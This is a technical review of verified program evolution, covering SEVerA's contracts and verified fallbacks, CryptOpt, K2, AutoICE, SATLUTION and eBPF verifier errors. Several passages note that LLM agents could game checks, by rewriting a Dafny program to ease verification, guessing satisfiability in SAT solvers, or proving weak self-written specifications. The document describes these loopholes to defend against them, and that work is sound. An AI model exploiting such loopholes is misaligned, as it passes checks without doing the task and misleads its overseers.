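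*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that constrained decoding cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer if that answer satisfies the constraint and the prompt and any preceding reasoning are the same with and without the constraint. Suppose the next token of the correct answer has probability *p*, and the tokens the decoder allows there have total probability *z*. Blocking the other tokens changes *p* to *p*/*z*, which is at least *p* because *z* is at most 1. Since this holds at every token, the probability of the whole answer cannot fall.

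In the meeting example, the chance of getting 30 stays at exactly 10%, because the decoder allows both "0" and "30" as the first token. The theorem therefore rules out a loss but does not guarantee a gain. It also counts 0.5 as wrong from the start, because the calendar could not use it.

Ray's calendar result is harder to explain. When the prompt asked for the format but nothing enforced it, the model's answers were also 100% valid, and 91.5% were correct, compared with 48.0% under the enforced schema. If the model already writes only answers that the decoder allows, the decoder blocks nothing and accuracy should stay the same. Something other than the required record must therefore have differed, such as the prompt's wording or the spacing and field order that the decoder allowed.

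Other evidence also points to the prompt. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format fixed across eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that used knowledge of the task. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the decoder allowed only four-letter answers. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) finds that asking for a structured format worsens open models' reasoning, and that enforcing the format adds little further harm. Recent closed models are mostly unaffected.

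The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that has the model write an unconstrained draft and then uses the draft to produce the constrained answer. On school mathematics problems with a strict JSON format, the method raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.24% to 39.0%.

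Constraints may be more valuable when the decoder samples tokens more randomly, as a search might do to get varied candidates. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tests models that fill in text in any order instead of left to right. For one of them, switching from the most likely tokens to random sampling cut accuracy on a JSON task from 63.9% to 22.3%. With constraints, accuracy stayed close to its earlier level.

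### SEVerA's two kinds of goal

Constrained decoding works best for rules that a decoder can apply to unfinished text, and it needs access to the model's token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide. *SEVerA* (Self-Evolving Verified Agents; Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks finished answers instead. It uses a planner model to write agent programs that call language models or smaller neural networks, which it can then fine-tune.

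Most evolutionary systems only maximise a score. SEVerA also has to satisfy a contract, with a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ that the output must then meet. For an agent *f* and a score *R*, the problem is:

```
maximise    the average of R(x, f(x)) over the training examples
subject to  Ψ(x, f(x)) for every input x that satisfies Φ(x)
```

The score depends on a limited set of examples, while the contract covers every valid input.

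One of their tasks uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier often needs hints, called annotations, to prove that a program meets its specification. The agent receives a program and must add annotations that make the proof succeed. It could cheat by changing the program into one that is easier to verify, so the contract requires the output to be a readable Dafny program that matches the input in everything except annotations. The score is 1 if the verifier then succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

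### The guarded model call

No agent in SEVerA may call a model directly. Every call goes through a wrapper that works like this:

```
errors = none
repeat up to 5 times:
    answer = model(prompt, errors)
    if answer meets the contract: return answer
    errors = the conditions that answer failed
return fallback(input, answer)
```

The planner writes a prompt, a contract and a fallback for each call. The contract may combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", but may not contain "for every" or "there exists", so a computer can check any answer by evaluating each condition. If an answer fails, the next prompt lists the conditions it failed.

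The *verified fallback* is a simple program that uses no language model or neural network. Dafny must prove that the fallback meets the contract for every valid input before SEVerA accepts the wrapper. If a call must return a number between two limits, the fallback can move an out-of-range answer to the nearest limit. For the annotation task, the fallback returns the original program, which matches itself.

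The wrapper returns an answer only if the answer has just passed the contract check or comes from the fallback, which Dafny has proved correct. This holds whatever the model's parameters are. Fine-tuning changes only those parameters, so it can affect how often the fallback runs but cannot make the wrapper return an answer that breaks the contract.

### The four stages

SEVerA's *ideation* stage produces the guarded calls. In the *search* stage, the planner writes an agent program that uses them. In the *verification* stage, Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the overall contract, relying only on the contracts of the guarded calls. If the proof fails, the planner receives the program paths that Dafny could not verify and tries again. In the *learning* stage, SEVerA fine-tunes the models inside a verified agent, if it has access to their parameters. It then runs the best agent so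 far on the training examples and reports to the planner where that agent did badly.

A task from Banerjee and colleagues shows how the stages work together. The agent has to recover an unknown formula from noisy data. The true formula is √(1.23*x*), and the contract contains two facts about it. The output must be at least *x*^0.8 when *x* is from 0 to 1, and at least √*x* when *x* is at least 1.

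In the ideation stage, the planner created a guarded call that uses a small neural network to return a number between two given limits. Its first program was *ax* + *b*, where guarded calls set *a* and *b* to values between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected this program because *a* and *b* could both be zero, making the output zero for every *x*.

Another program computed *a* times *x*^*d*, with *a* between 1 and 1.5 and *d* between 0.5 and 0.8. For *x* above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so *x*^*d* is at least *x*^0.5, which is √*x*. For *x* below 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller result, so *x*^*d* is at least *x*^0.8. Multiplying by *a* cannot lower either result, because *a* is at least 1. The program therefore meets the contract for every *a* and *d* in those ranges, so the learning stage could use any of these values. It produced *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, which made the program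 very close to the true formula.

### How often the fallback runs

If each sample passes the check independently with probability *p*, all five fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. This is about 1% when *p* is 0.6 and 17% when *p* is 0.3, so halving the pass rate in this case makes the fallback about 16 times as common.

Real samples aren't independent. Error feedback changes the prompt after each failure, which should make the next attempt more likely to pass. Differences between inputs make it less likely to pass. If half the inputs always pass and half never do, the average *p* is 0.5 and the formula predicts a fallback rate of 3%, but the true rate is 50%. Designers therefore have to measure the rate on realistic inputs.

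Banerjee and colleagues tested the feedback on HumanEvalDafny, a set of annotation tasks. With the feedback, the share of tasks in which the fallback supplied the final output fell from 9.1% to 5.1%, and the success rate rose from 88.8% to 97.0%.

### Results

The table compares SEVerA with the best earlier system on each task and with a version of SEVerA that searched without the contract. The retail and airline tasks come from a benchmark for customer-service agents, in which every action must follow company policy, such as the rules on who may get a refund. In GSM-Symbolic, the agent writes formulas that answer school mathematics questions, and the contract requires only that each formula be well formed. A Dafny task counts as a success only if the agent left the program unchanged apart from annotations.

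| Task (test cases) | Best earlier system | SEVerA without contract | Violations without contract | SEVerA | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (about 100) | 86.9% | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench (about 700) | 81.6% | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Retail (about 100) | 42.2% | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline (38) | 39.4% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
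| GSM-Symbolic (about 50) | 44.7% | not reported | not reported | 66.0% | 2.1% |

The full version of SEVerA had no violations on any of these tasks, as the proof predicts, so the test mainly confirms that the software matched the proof. The success rates are less certain. On the airline tasks, the rates of 52.6% and 44.7% correspond to 20 and 17 solved tasks. Banerjee and colleagues also highlight that SEVerA with a small open model beat an earlier constrained agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by 20 tasks to 18. The DafnyBench result is based on far more cases.

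On GSM-Symbolic, the best earlier system used constrained decoding and still had violations in 2.1% of cases. Constrained decoding ensures only that each partial answer can be extended to a valid one, and generation can stop before the answer is complete.

Fine-tuning raised SEVerA's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic from 53.2% to 55.3% when the model was tuned only to meet the contracts, to 61.7% when it was tuned only for correct answers, and to 66.0% when it was tuned for both. Violations stayed at zero throughout. The test set is so small that the gain from tuning for the contracts alone amounts to one extra correct answer.

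The formula-recovery tests compare SEVerA with two evolutionary methods on 35 problems. PySR, a widely used genetic-programming tool, searches for formulas that fit the data, and its formulas broke the known bounds on 22 problems. LLM-SR, which evolves formulas with a language model, broke them on 11 or 12, depending on the noise. SEVerA found a verified formula for 33 problems and returned nothing for the other two. Even where PySR's formulas respected the bounds, SEVerA's had smaller average errors. However, the bounds are facts about the answer, so SEVerA had information that a search based on the data alone would lack.

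### Do contracts improve the search?

Banerjee and colleagues argue that contracts make the search better as well as safer, because ruling out shortcuts pushes the planner towards programs that solve the task. They also prove that a guarded agent can always do at least as well as the bare model if a verified fallback exists and the score ranks every answer that meets the contract above every answer that breaks it. The guard keeps the model's valid answers and replaces only the others. However, they prove only that such an agent exists, and the search still has to find it.

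The DafnyBench results support part of the claim. The version with the contract solved 89.1% of tasks and the version without it solved 79.2%, a gap too large to attribute to chance with 700 programs. Preventing cheating does not fully explain the gap, because the version without the contract would have reached only 84.8% even if every cheating solution had counted as a success.

However, besides restricting which programs the search may keep, the version with a contract also gives the planner the rules and allows each model call up to five attempts, with feedback on its errors. On HumanEvalDafny, the success rate was 84.8% without the contract, 88.8% with the contract but no error feedback, and 97.0% with both. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore depends on the error feedback, which is used while the finished agent is running.

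Banerjee and colleagues also credit specialised components that the search produced, such as one that repairs an annotated program after the comparison with the original fails. This component can never run in their published Dafny agent, because every guarded call already guarantees that its answer passes the comparison, so the failure that would trigger the repair never reaches the agent. For the same reason, the published GSM-Symbolic agent can never run its three components for repairing badly formed formulas.

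SEVerA still beat the best earlier systems by 5.9 to 21.3 percentage points when Banerjee and colleagues excluded every case in which the fallback supplied the final output, so the fallback does not explain the gains. Contracts clearly helped produce better agents, but the evidence that they improved the search itself is weaker. A cleaner experiment would give two versions of the system the same rules, retries and feedback, but let the verifier reject candidates in only one.

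### What the guarantee assumes

SEVerA guarantees that if the axioms are true, every output meets the contract. The axioms are statements about library functions, such as "comparing a program with itself finds no differences". The user supplies them, and Dafny assumes they are true without proving them. If two axioms contradict each other, Dafny can prove anything from them, including that a faulty agent is safe.

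An axiom can also be true in mathematics but false on a computer. The library for the formula task includes the axiom that a square root multiplied by itself gives the original number. Standard floating-point arithmetic rounds √2, and squaring the result gives 2.0000000000000004. An agent whose proof relies on this axiom could slightly violate a bound if it runs in floating-point arithmetic.

The checkers are part of the trusted base too. If the program that compares Dafny files overlooks some kind of change, the agent can make that change and still pass the check. SEVerA also assumes that every library function halts and always gives the same result for the same input. Dafny verifies the agent as Dafny code, but the agent runs in Python after an automatic translation, and nobody has proved that the translator preserves the agent's behaviour. The design's main achievement is keeping the language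 model out of the trusted base.

The contract doesn't limit resource use, so a designer still has to add the budgets from the previous section. The published Dafny agent makes up to five guarded calls of up to five samples each, so one task can use 25 model calls. On average, SEVerA took 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as a single model call on the Dafny tasks. The contract also guarantees only the properties it specifies. In 47.4% of the airline tasks, the agent followed every rule but failed to resolve the customer's request.

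### When a fallback is safe but useless

The fallback for GSM-Symbolic returns "0" for every question. This is a well-formed formula, so it always meets the contract, but it was never the correct answer in the tests. An agent that always used this fallback would have no violations and 0% accuracy. On DafnyBench, returning the original program succeeded on 29.3% of programs because some need no extra annotations.

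The customer-service fallback hands the conversation to a person, which Banerjee and colleagues take as an axiom always complies with policy. A handoff may be the best response to a difficult request, but at the measured rate it would happen in about one in five airline conversations, and a person has to be available to answer. A violation rate of zero therefore means little without the fallback rate.

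A fallback can also mislead the program that receives it. If the program gets "0", it can't tell whether the model calculated that answer or the guard returned it after five failed attempts. The wrapper could return a flag with each answer showing its source. Banerjee and colleagues suggest instead that a failed call should raise an error that the surrounding program must handle.

The flag would also help the search, because the outer loop could count each candidate's fallbacks just as it counts a shield's interventions. Scoring the fallback alone gives a baseline that any evolved component should beat. If an evolved cache rule that falls back to LRU does no better than LRU alone, the designer can drop the rule and keep LRU.

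## Proving that an evolved program computes the right result

An answer can have the right form and still be wrong. Tests catch many such errors but easily miss rare ones. Suppose an evolved program takes one 32-bit number as input and gives a wrong answer for just one of the 4.3 billion (2³²) possible inputs. A million random tests have only a 0.02% chance of including that input.

In this case, the designer could test every input, which would take about seven minutes at ten million tests a second. But if the program takes two such numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, and even a billion tests a second would take 585 years.

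A designer who needs more than tests can prove that the winning program computes the same results as one people already trust. The designer can also run a verifier during the search and use its results to help select which candidates survive, or leave the program unproved and check each of its answers.

### Comparing a program with a trusted one

Evolved programs often replace slower ones that already give the right results. The specification is then simply that the new program must return the same output as the old one for every input. *Equivalence checking* tries to prove this. One common method translates both programs into logical formulas and has a solver search for an input on which their outputs differ. Any such input is a *counterexample* that shows the new program is wrong. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent.

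Rice's theorem rules out a method that can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same result. If the programs have no loops and use fixed-size numbers, a solver can always decide this in principle, though it may take far too long.

### CryptOpt

Web browsers do arithmetic on very large numbers whenever they set up a secure connection. A tool called Fiat Cryptography generates code for this arithmetic from a mathematical description, along with a proof in the Coq proof assistant that the code is correct. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), routines from this tool have replaced several unverified ones in the cryptographic library BoringSSL. But an ordinary compiler still had to turn the generated code into machine instructions. The compiled code was slower than experts' handwritten code, and a compiler bug could introduce an error that the proof didn't cover.

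In 2023, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt*, replaced the compiler with a random search and a proved checker. The search works as follows:

1. Generate 20 versions of the routine in assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions, making arbitrary choices wherever several would work.
2. Mutate each version 1,000 times. A mutation either swaps an instruction for another with the same effect or moves an operation earlier or later, without moving it ahead of its inputs or behind the first use of its result.
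3. After each mutation, time the old and new versions on the actual processor and keep the new one unless it is slower.
4. Continue with only the fastest version for another 180,000 mutations.
5. Check that the final program is equivalent to the one from Fiat Cryptography.

The mutations are supposed to preserve the program's results, so the last step mainly guards against bugs in the search software. To compare two programs, the checker runs each once with symbols in place of numbers. Suppose the original computes *a* + *b* + *c*, while the evolved program adds *c* to *b* and then adds *a*. The checker lists the terms in each sum and sorts them. Both lists are then *a*, *b*, *c*, so the programs agree for all values of the three inputs.

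This rule would not help if the evolved program shifted a number's binary digits three places to the left instead of multiplying the number by 8. The checker would reject this correct program unless it had another rule stating that the two operations give the same result. Kuepper and colleagues therefore designed the search and the checker together, so that the checker can handle every kind of change the search makes and should always accept a correct program.

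Designing them together also kept the checker simple. The programs contain no loops or branches and use only simple memory addresses, so the checker can omit the most complicated parts of a general-purpose solver. The checker is small enough that the researchers could prove it correct in Coq. The proof therefore does not require trusting the search, the C compiler or the checker's rules, but it still requires trusting Coq and a formal description of what the processor's instructions do.

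The final check took between 0.06 and 315 seconds on average, depending on the routine. For the slowest routine, checking after each of the 200,000 mutations would have taken two years. Checking only at the end is safe, because a faulty program still can't pass, but it risks wasting the whole run. If a bug corrupted the program early on, every later version would probably inherit the error.

Kuepper and colleagues tested multiplication and squaring for nine number systems on ten processors. On average, the evolved code ran 1.74 times as fast as code from the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. The evolved code was slightly slower than GCC's for two multiplication routines of more than 500 instructions, perhaps because a single mutation changes the running time of such a long program too little to guide the search.

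The advantage over expert programmers was much smaller. When the researchers put evolved routines into two of OpenSSL's implementations of a complete cryptographic operation, one became about 1% faster and the other about 1% slower. Matching expert code automatically, with a proof, is still useful because experts have to repeat their work for each number system and often for each new processor. On the three newest Intel processors in the test, CryptOpt's versions were the fastest.

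### K2 and checking inside the loop

CryptOpt can postpone its check because its mutations preserve the program's results. *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes K2, a search that improves BPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the Linux kernel for tasks such as handling network traffic. K2's mutations are much freer than CryptOpt's. K2 may replace any instruction with a random one or delete it, so most of its candidates compute something different from the original program.

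K2 first runs each candidate on a set of tests. Only if the candidate passes them all does K2 use a solver to compare it with the original. If the solver finds a counterexample, K2 adds it to the tests so that later candidates with similar mistakes fail quickly. K2 also stores the solver's results, which eliminates at least 93% of the remaining solver calls.

A candidate's cost depends on how far its test outputs are from the correct ones, whether the solver has proved it equivalent to the original, how long or slow it is, and whether it is unsafe. K2 occasionally continues from a candidate with a higher cost, even an unsafe one, because further changes to it may produce a better program. This does no harm because K2 runs candidates in its own interpreter, outside the kernel, and returns only programs that are safe and equivalent to the original.

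The solver was initially far too slow for this, averaging more than three hours per comparison in a test on eight programs. Xu and colleagues reduced the average to 0.026 seconds by dividing memory into separate regions, working out many addresses in advance and comparing only a short stretch of changed instructions. These shortcuts depend on restrictions in the BPF language, so they may not work for ordinary programs.

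Across 19 programs, K2's versions were 6% to 26% shorter than the best ones from a standard compiler. The kernel's safety checker, which the next section covers, accepted all 38 programs that Xu and colleagues loaded. Finding the shortest version took from six seconds for one program to nearly two days for the largest.

Equivalence checking works only if a trusted program exists and the new one should return the same results. An evolved cache rule is supposed to evict different items than LRU does, so an equivalence check against LRU would reject every improvement. For such programs, the designer has to state the required properties directly.

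### Why pass or fail is a poor score

Genetic programming usually scores candidates by running them. Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, used a model checker instead. One task was mutual exclusion, in which two processes share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at a time. The specification also requires that a process that requests the printer eventually gets it.

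A model checker normally returns only a yes or a no for each property, possibly with a counterexample. This gives selection little to work with, because a nearly correct program gets the same score as a hopeless one. Suppose a correct program is three particular mutations away, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any attempt. If only the complete solution scores, selection doesn't favour programs with one or two of the mutations, and a single attempt has a one in a billion chance of making all three. If each mutation raises the score, the search can keep each one as it appears, in any order, and finds all three in about 1,800 attempts on average.

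Katz and Peled therefore gave each property four levels:

1. No run of the program satisfies the property.
2. Some runs satisfy it and others don't.
3. A run can violate it only by avoiding a successful path at infinitely many choices, like a coin that never lands heads however often someone tosses it.
4. Every run satisfies it.

Some properties also take priority over others. A program earns no credit for prompt access until it stops the two processes from printing at the same time. Otherwise, a program that let both print whenever they liked would earn credit for never keeping either waiting, even though it fails the more basic requirement. The search subtracts a little from the score for length.

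One run found a program that enforced mutual exclusion but could leave a process waiting forever. A mutation then added a line that stored a value the program never used, which slightly lowered the score because the program was longer. Another mutation changed a loop condition to use that value, and the resulting program met every requirement. It was similar to Dekker's algorithm, the classic 1960s solution. A search that rejected every drop in score would have discarded the intermediate step.

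### Turning counterexamples into tests

In another task, Katz and Peled replaced the model checker with a solver and evolved a program to average two whole numbers, rounding down. The table shows three of the candidates, each with an input on which it fails when the numbers are 32-bit.

| Candidate | Input that exposes an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers, then halve the sum | 3 billion and 3 billion | 852,516,352, because the sum is too large to store |
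| Halve each number, rounding down, then add | 3 and 5 | 3 instead of 4, because each half loses its remainder |
| (X and Y) + half of (X xor Y) | None | Correct for every input |

In the third formula, "X and Y" keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and "X xor Y" keeps those that are 1 in only one of them. In X + Y, the shared digits count twice and the others once, so the sum is 2 × (X and Y) + (X xor Y). Halving this gives the formula, which can't overflow because it never stores the full sum.

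The solver produced a counterexample for each wrong candidate, and the search kept it as a test for later candidates. Running a test is much faster than proving a program correct, and the number of tests passed gives selection a finer score than the solver's verdict. In 2017, Krzysztof Krawiec and co-authors developed the same idea under the name *counterexample-driven genetic programming*. The solver only needs to examine candidates that already do well on the collected tests.

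A counterexample is only an input, so the search needs a way to judge whether a candidate's output is correct. It can run a trusted program on the same input, as K2 does, or check the output against the contract. The tests concentrate on inputs that earlier candidates got wrong, so a program that passes 90% of them may be wrong far more or far less than 10% of the time in ordinary use.

This method gives a proof only when the solver can cover every case. A model checker can examine a protocol for three processes, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a protocol works for any number of them. In such cases, Katz and Peled evolve difficult configurations of processes alongside the programs. They used this approach to find a configuration that made a published coordination protocol fail, then evolved a correction that changed a single line. The corrected protocol has passed checks only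 on particular configurations, which is strong testing but not a proof that it works for all of them.

### AutoICE and the use of error messages

*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) got good results even with a very coarse score of 0, 1 or 2. The system uses a language model to turn an English description into a C program with a formal specification. A candidate gets one point if its code and specification are well formed, and another if a verifier proves that the code meets the specification.

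This works because each prompt for a new version gives the model the verifier's reports on one or two earlier candidates, in addition to the score. In one example, a program to find the largest number in a list was correct, but the verifier couldn't prove it. The report identified the part of the specification that had failed. The model then added two statements about what the loop had established so far, and the proof succeeded. Random mutation can't use such a report, so it depends much more on a graded score.

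On a set of 56 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced verified programs in 44% of single attempts. A simple loop that returned the verifier's errors to the model raised this to 85%, and AutoICE reached 90%, so most of the improvement doesn't require a population. Evolution made a larger difference for some weaker models. On a set of 12 problems, a model with 32 billion parameters produced verified programs for 75% with the full method, and for 25% when Luo and colleagues kept the varied starting programs but removed the evolution.

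However, "verified" here means only that the program meets a specification that the model itself wrote. A full specification for finding the largest number in a list requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to be one of those numbers. If the model omits the second requirement, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store will pass.

The search also favors weak specifications, because it stops at the first candidate that scores 2 and a weak specification is often easier to prove than a complete one. The designer should therefore fix the specification before the search starts, as SEVerA does with its overall contract, and let the model write only the code and the intermediate statements that help the proof.

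### Checking each answer

Some programs are too large or change too quickly to prove correct, but their answers are easy to check. SAT solvers are one example. A *SAT solver* takes a logical formula and determines whether any choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify computer chips, among many other things. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) evolved SAT solvers with a system called SATLUTION.

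If a solver finds such a choice, anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula. If the solver reports that none exists, it has to provide a proof. Suppose a formula requires all of the following:

- *a* or *b*
- not *a*, or *b*
- not *b*

Whether *a* is true or false, the first two conditions together require *b*, which contradicts the third. Proofs for real formulas can have millions of such steps. Solvers write these proofs in a standard format called DRAT, and a separate, much simpler program checks each step.

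SATLUTION started from five solvers from a 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, language-model agents planned a change and edited the code, which runs to tens of thousands of lines. Every new version then had to pass two stages before its speed counted:

1. The code had to compile and run on 115 simple formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer.
2. The solver then had to work on a larger set of formulas with known answers. The system checked every solution by substitution and every proof with an outside DRAT checker.

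During the main run, 11 versions crashed on some problems and 4 failed the checks on their answers or proofs. The agents also worked under written rules that banned shortcuts such as guessing that a formula has a solution. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without these rules, 7 versions failed and 8 were much slower.

Yu and colleagues then tested the evolved solvers on problems from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems within the time limit. The competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. This is a strong result because engineers have been improving these solvers for decades.

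The evidence that the evolved solvers are correct comes from testing. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems, but those problems are only a sample. If a solver makes no errors on 400 randomly chosen problems, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, because a solver with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 400. Formulas from a new field might also trigger bugs that the competition problems did not.

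The remedy is to keep the checker running after the search ends. If software checks every solution and proof before anyone uses the result, a bug in the evolved solver can waste time or leave a question unanswered, but it can't cause a wrong answer to be accepted. The trusted base then contains the checker instead of the solver. However, checking a long proof can take as long as finding it.

This method works only for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as FunSearch's cap sets. It wouldn't work for cache evictions.

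### Verification as a fitness function

Adam Chlipala, one of CryptOpt's developers, argues that formal verification can give evolution a much faster *fitness function*, the measure a search uses to score its candidates. Natural selection may take an animal's whole lifetime to expose a weakness, and a software test reveals only what happens in the situations it covers. A proof can cover every situation in advance, and a computer can often check it very quickly, even if it took a long time to find. People who distrust each other could also exchange improved programs and check each other's proofs. A language model could then propose the changes without anyone having to trust it.

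The argument is convincing when the designer can write a precise specification and the checks run quickly. CryptOpt meets both conditions, because a short formula defines multiplication in each number system and most of the final checks took seconds. But CryptOpt scores candidates by measured speed and runs the checker once, at the end, so it is better evidence for using verification to accept or reject the final program than for using it as a fitness function.

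The systems that did use verification for scoring had to work around two problems. Katz and Peled needed partial credit and collected tests because a bare verdict was too coarse. Xu and colleagues needed a roughly millionfold speedup before they could use a solver in the search.

Finding a proof can also take much longer than checking it. If the search rejects candidates whose proofs take too long to find, selection will favour programs that are easy to prove correct, which may not be the best ones.

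Kohli's search for quantum programs, in which the proofs also establish resource use, comes closest to what Chlipala describes. A proof cannot supply a cache rule's score in this way, so the search for cache rules still has to replay recorded requests.

### What proofs cost now

The traditional objection to proving evolved programs correct is that proofs take too much expert work. In 2009, a team finished proving that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. That is far too slow for a system that produces a new candidate program every few minutes.

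Language models have made this objection much weaker for small programs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoICE used about ten model calls per problem to write the code, the specification and the statements needed for the proof. At the price Li and colleagues reported for termination proofs in 2026, proving that 100 finalists halt would cost $1.50 and take less than two hours on one machine. SEVerA's agents, also from 2026, completed most of their Dafny proofs.

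These figures come mostly from short programs, often a single function. A proof about a large system also has to cover how its parts interact, and the work required may grow faster than the code. Work on larger targets is under way, particularly in cryptography. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), for example, cites a modified version of an existing Rust cipher library that its developers checked with a verifier called Verus.

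The total work depends mainly on how many candidates need a proof. Tests built from collected counterexamples can keep that number small by rejecting most faulty candidates before the proof stage.

### Proving a theorem and specifying a program

AI systems can now prove difficult mathematical theorems in a form that a computer can check. This is good evidence that they can find long proofs, but weaker evidence that people can obtain correct software. In mathematics, the statement to be proved usually exists before the proof, and experts can agree on what it means. For example, the September 2026 result about the Collatz loop concerns a question that takes two sentences to explain.

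With software, someone first has to write the statement to be proved, and it is easy to get wrong even for a simple task. Suppose a search has to evolve a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. If the designer adds that every item in the input must appear in the output and nothing else may, a program that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 still passes. The specification also has to require that each item appear the same number of times in both lists.

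This problem remains when proofs become easier to produce, and it can become more pressing, because a search that can prove thousands of candidates has thousands of chances to find a loophole. Before starting the search, the designer can test the gate on a few deliberately wrong programs, such as the two faulty sorters above. If the gate accepts any of them, the specification needs another condition.

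## How checkers reject safe programs and accept unsafe ones

Running a gate on deliberately wrong programs shows whether its specification is strong enough. However, the checker that enforces the specification may still reject a program that meets it, or may contain a bug and accept one that doesn't.

The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel both rejects safe programs and accepts unsafe ones, and researchers have documented its mistakes unusually well. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. eBPF is the current form of BPF, the language of the programs that K2 shortened. The verifier checks each program before it runs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties it tries to establish: that the program uses only memory it has permission to use, treats each piece of data as the right type,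 releases every lock it takes, stays within its small stack, avoids errors such as dividing by zero, and terminates.

### Following paths and tracking ranges

The verifier checks a program one instruction at a time without running it. The program keeps the numbers it is working on in eleven slots called registers, and at each instruction the verifier records which values each register could hold. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes this record as four ranges and a list of the bits known to be 0 or known to be 1. There are four ranges because a program can read the same register as signed or unsigned, and can use all 64 bits or only the lower 32.

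Each instruction changes the record:

- If a register holds 2 to 6 and the program adds 10, the range becomes 12 to 16.
- If the last four bits are 01x0, where x is unknown, and the rest are 0, the value must be 4 or 6. A range of 2 to 6 then shrinks to 4 to 6.
- If the range is 5 to 15 and the program tests whether the value is above 10, the verifier follows both paths, with 11 to 15 on one and 5 to 10 on the other.

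This technique is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It is sound if each range contains every value that could occur, because an operation that is safe for the whole range is then safe for the actual value. It is incomplete because the range may contain values that never occur. A register that can hold only 4 or 12 has a range of 4 to 12, which includes seven impossible values.

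The number of paths can also grow quickly, since twenty yes-or-no branches in a row can produce about a million. The verifier skips the rest of a path when an earlier check already covers it, but it rejects any program, safe or not, that would require it to process more than a million instructions.

### The 800-byte buffer

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first write may use the whole buffer and returns the number of bytes it used. The second write starts where the first one ended and may use only the space that is left, so it always ends at or before byte 800. For example, if the first record takes 300 bytes, the second can take at most 500.

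The verifier calculates the end of the second write from two separate ranges:

```
offset = bytes already used      0 to 800
length = 800 − offset            0 to 800
end    = offset + length         0 to 1600
```

The end could be 1600 only if the offset and the length were both 800, but an offset of 800 leaves a length of 0. The verifier cannot record this connection between the two numbers, so it treats 1600 as a possible end and rejects the program because 1600 is outside the buffer.

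More elaborate forms of abstract interpretation can record that two numbers add up to 800, but Cai and colleagues consider them impractical inside the kernel because they run slowly and would add a lot of code that everyone has to trust.

### Paths that no run can take

The verifier can also reject a safe program because of code that never runs. Suppose a register's known bits fix its value at 15, but its range is still 0 to 15. The program then branches if the value is at most 10. No run can take that branch, but an older version of the verifier compared only the range with the condition, so it followed the branch and cut the range to 0 to 10. When it next combined the range with the known bits, the minimum became 15 and the maximum 10.

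This contradiction proves that the program can never take this path, but the verifier reset the register to "any value" and continued. If later code on that path used the register to choose a memory address, the program would look unsafe. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace more than three years of bug reports about such contradictions. In one incident, after a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking system, and an entire cluster lost its network connections.

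The fix tests whether any number fits the whole record before the verifier follows a branch. Suppose the range is 5 to 11 and the bits are x100, which allow only 4 and 12. The first number from 5 up that matches the bits is 12. Since 12 is above the range, no number fits and the verifier can drop the path. The test added an average overhead of 1.48%.

### What false rejections cost

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers made because the verifier rejected a safe program. The table appears to include two more cases from other projects.

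| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Steer the compiler towards code that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Restructure the program so that the verifier keeps track of a value | 15 |
| Avoid a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrite a standard library function | 1 |

One added case is a cache that speeds up web services. In principle it needed only two programs, but its developers had to split it into seven, and passing data between them made it slower. The kernel's limits have risen since then.

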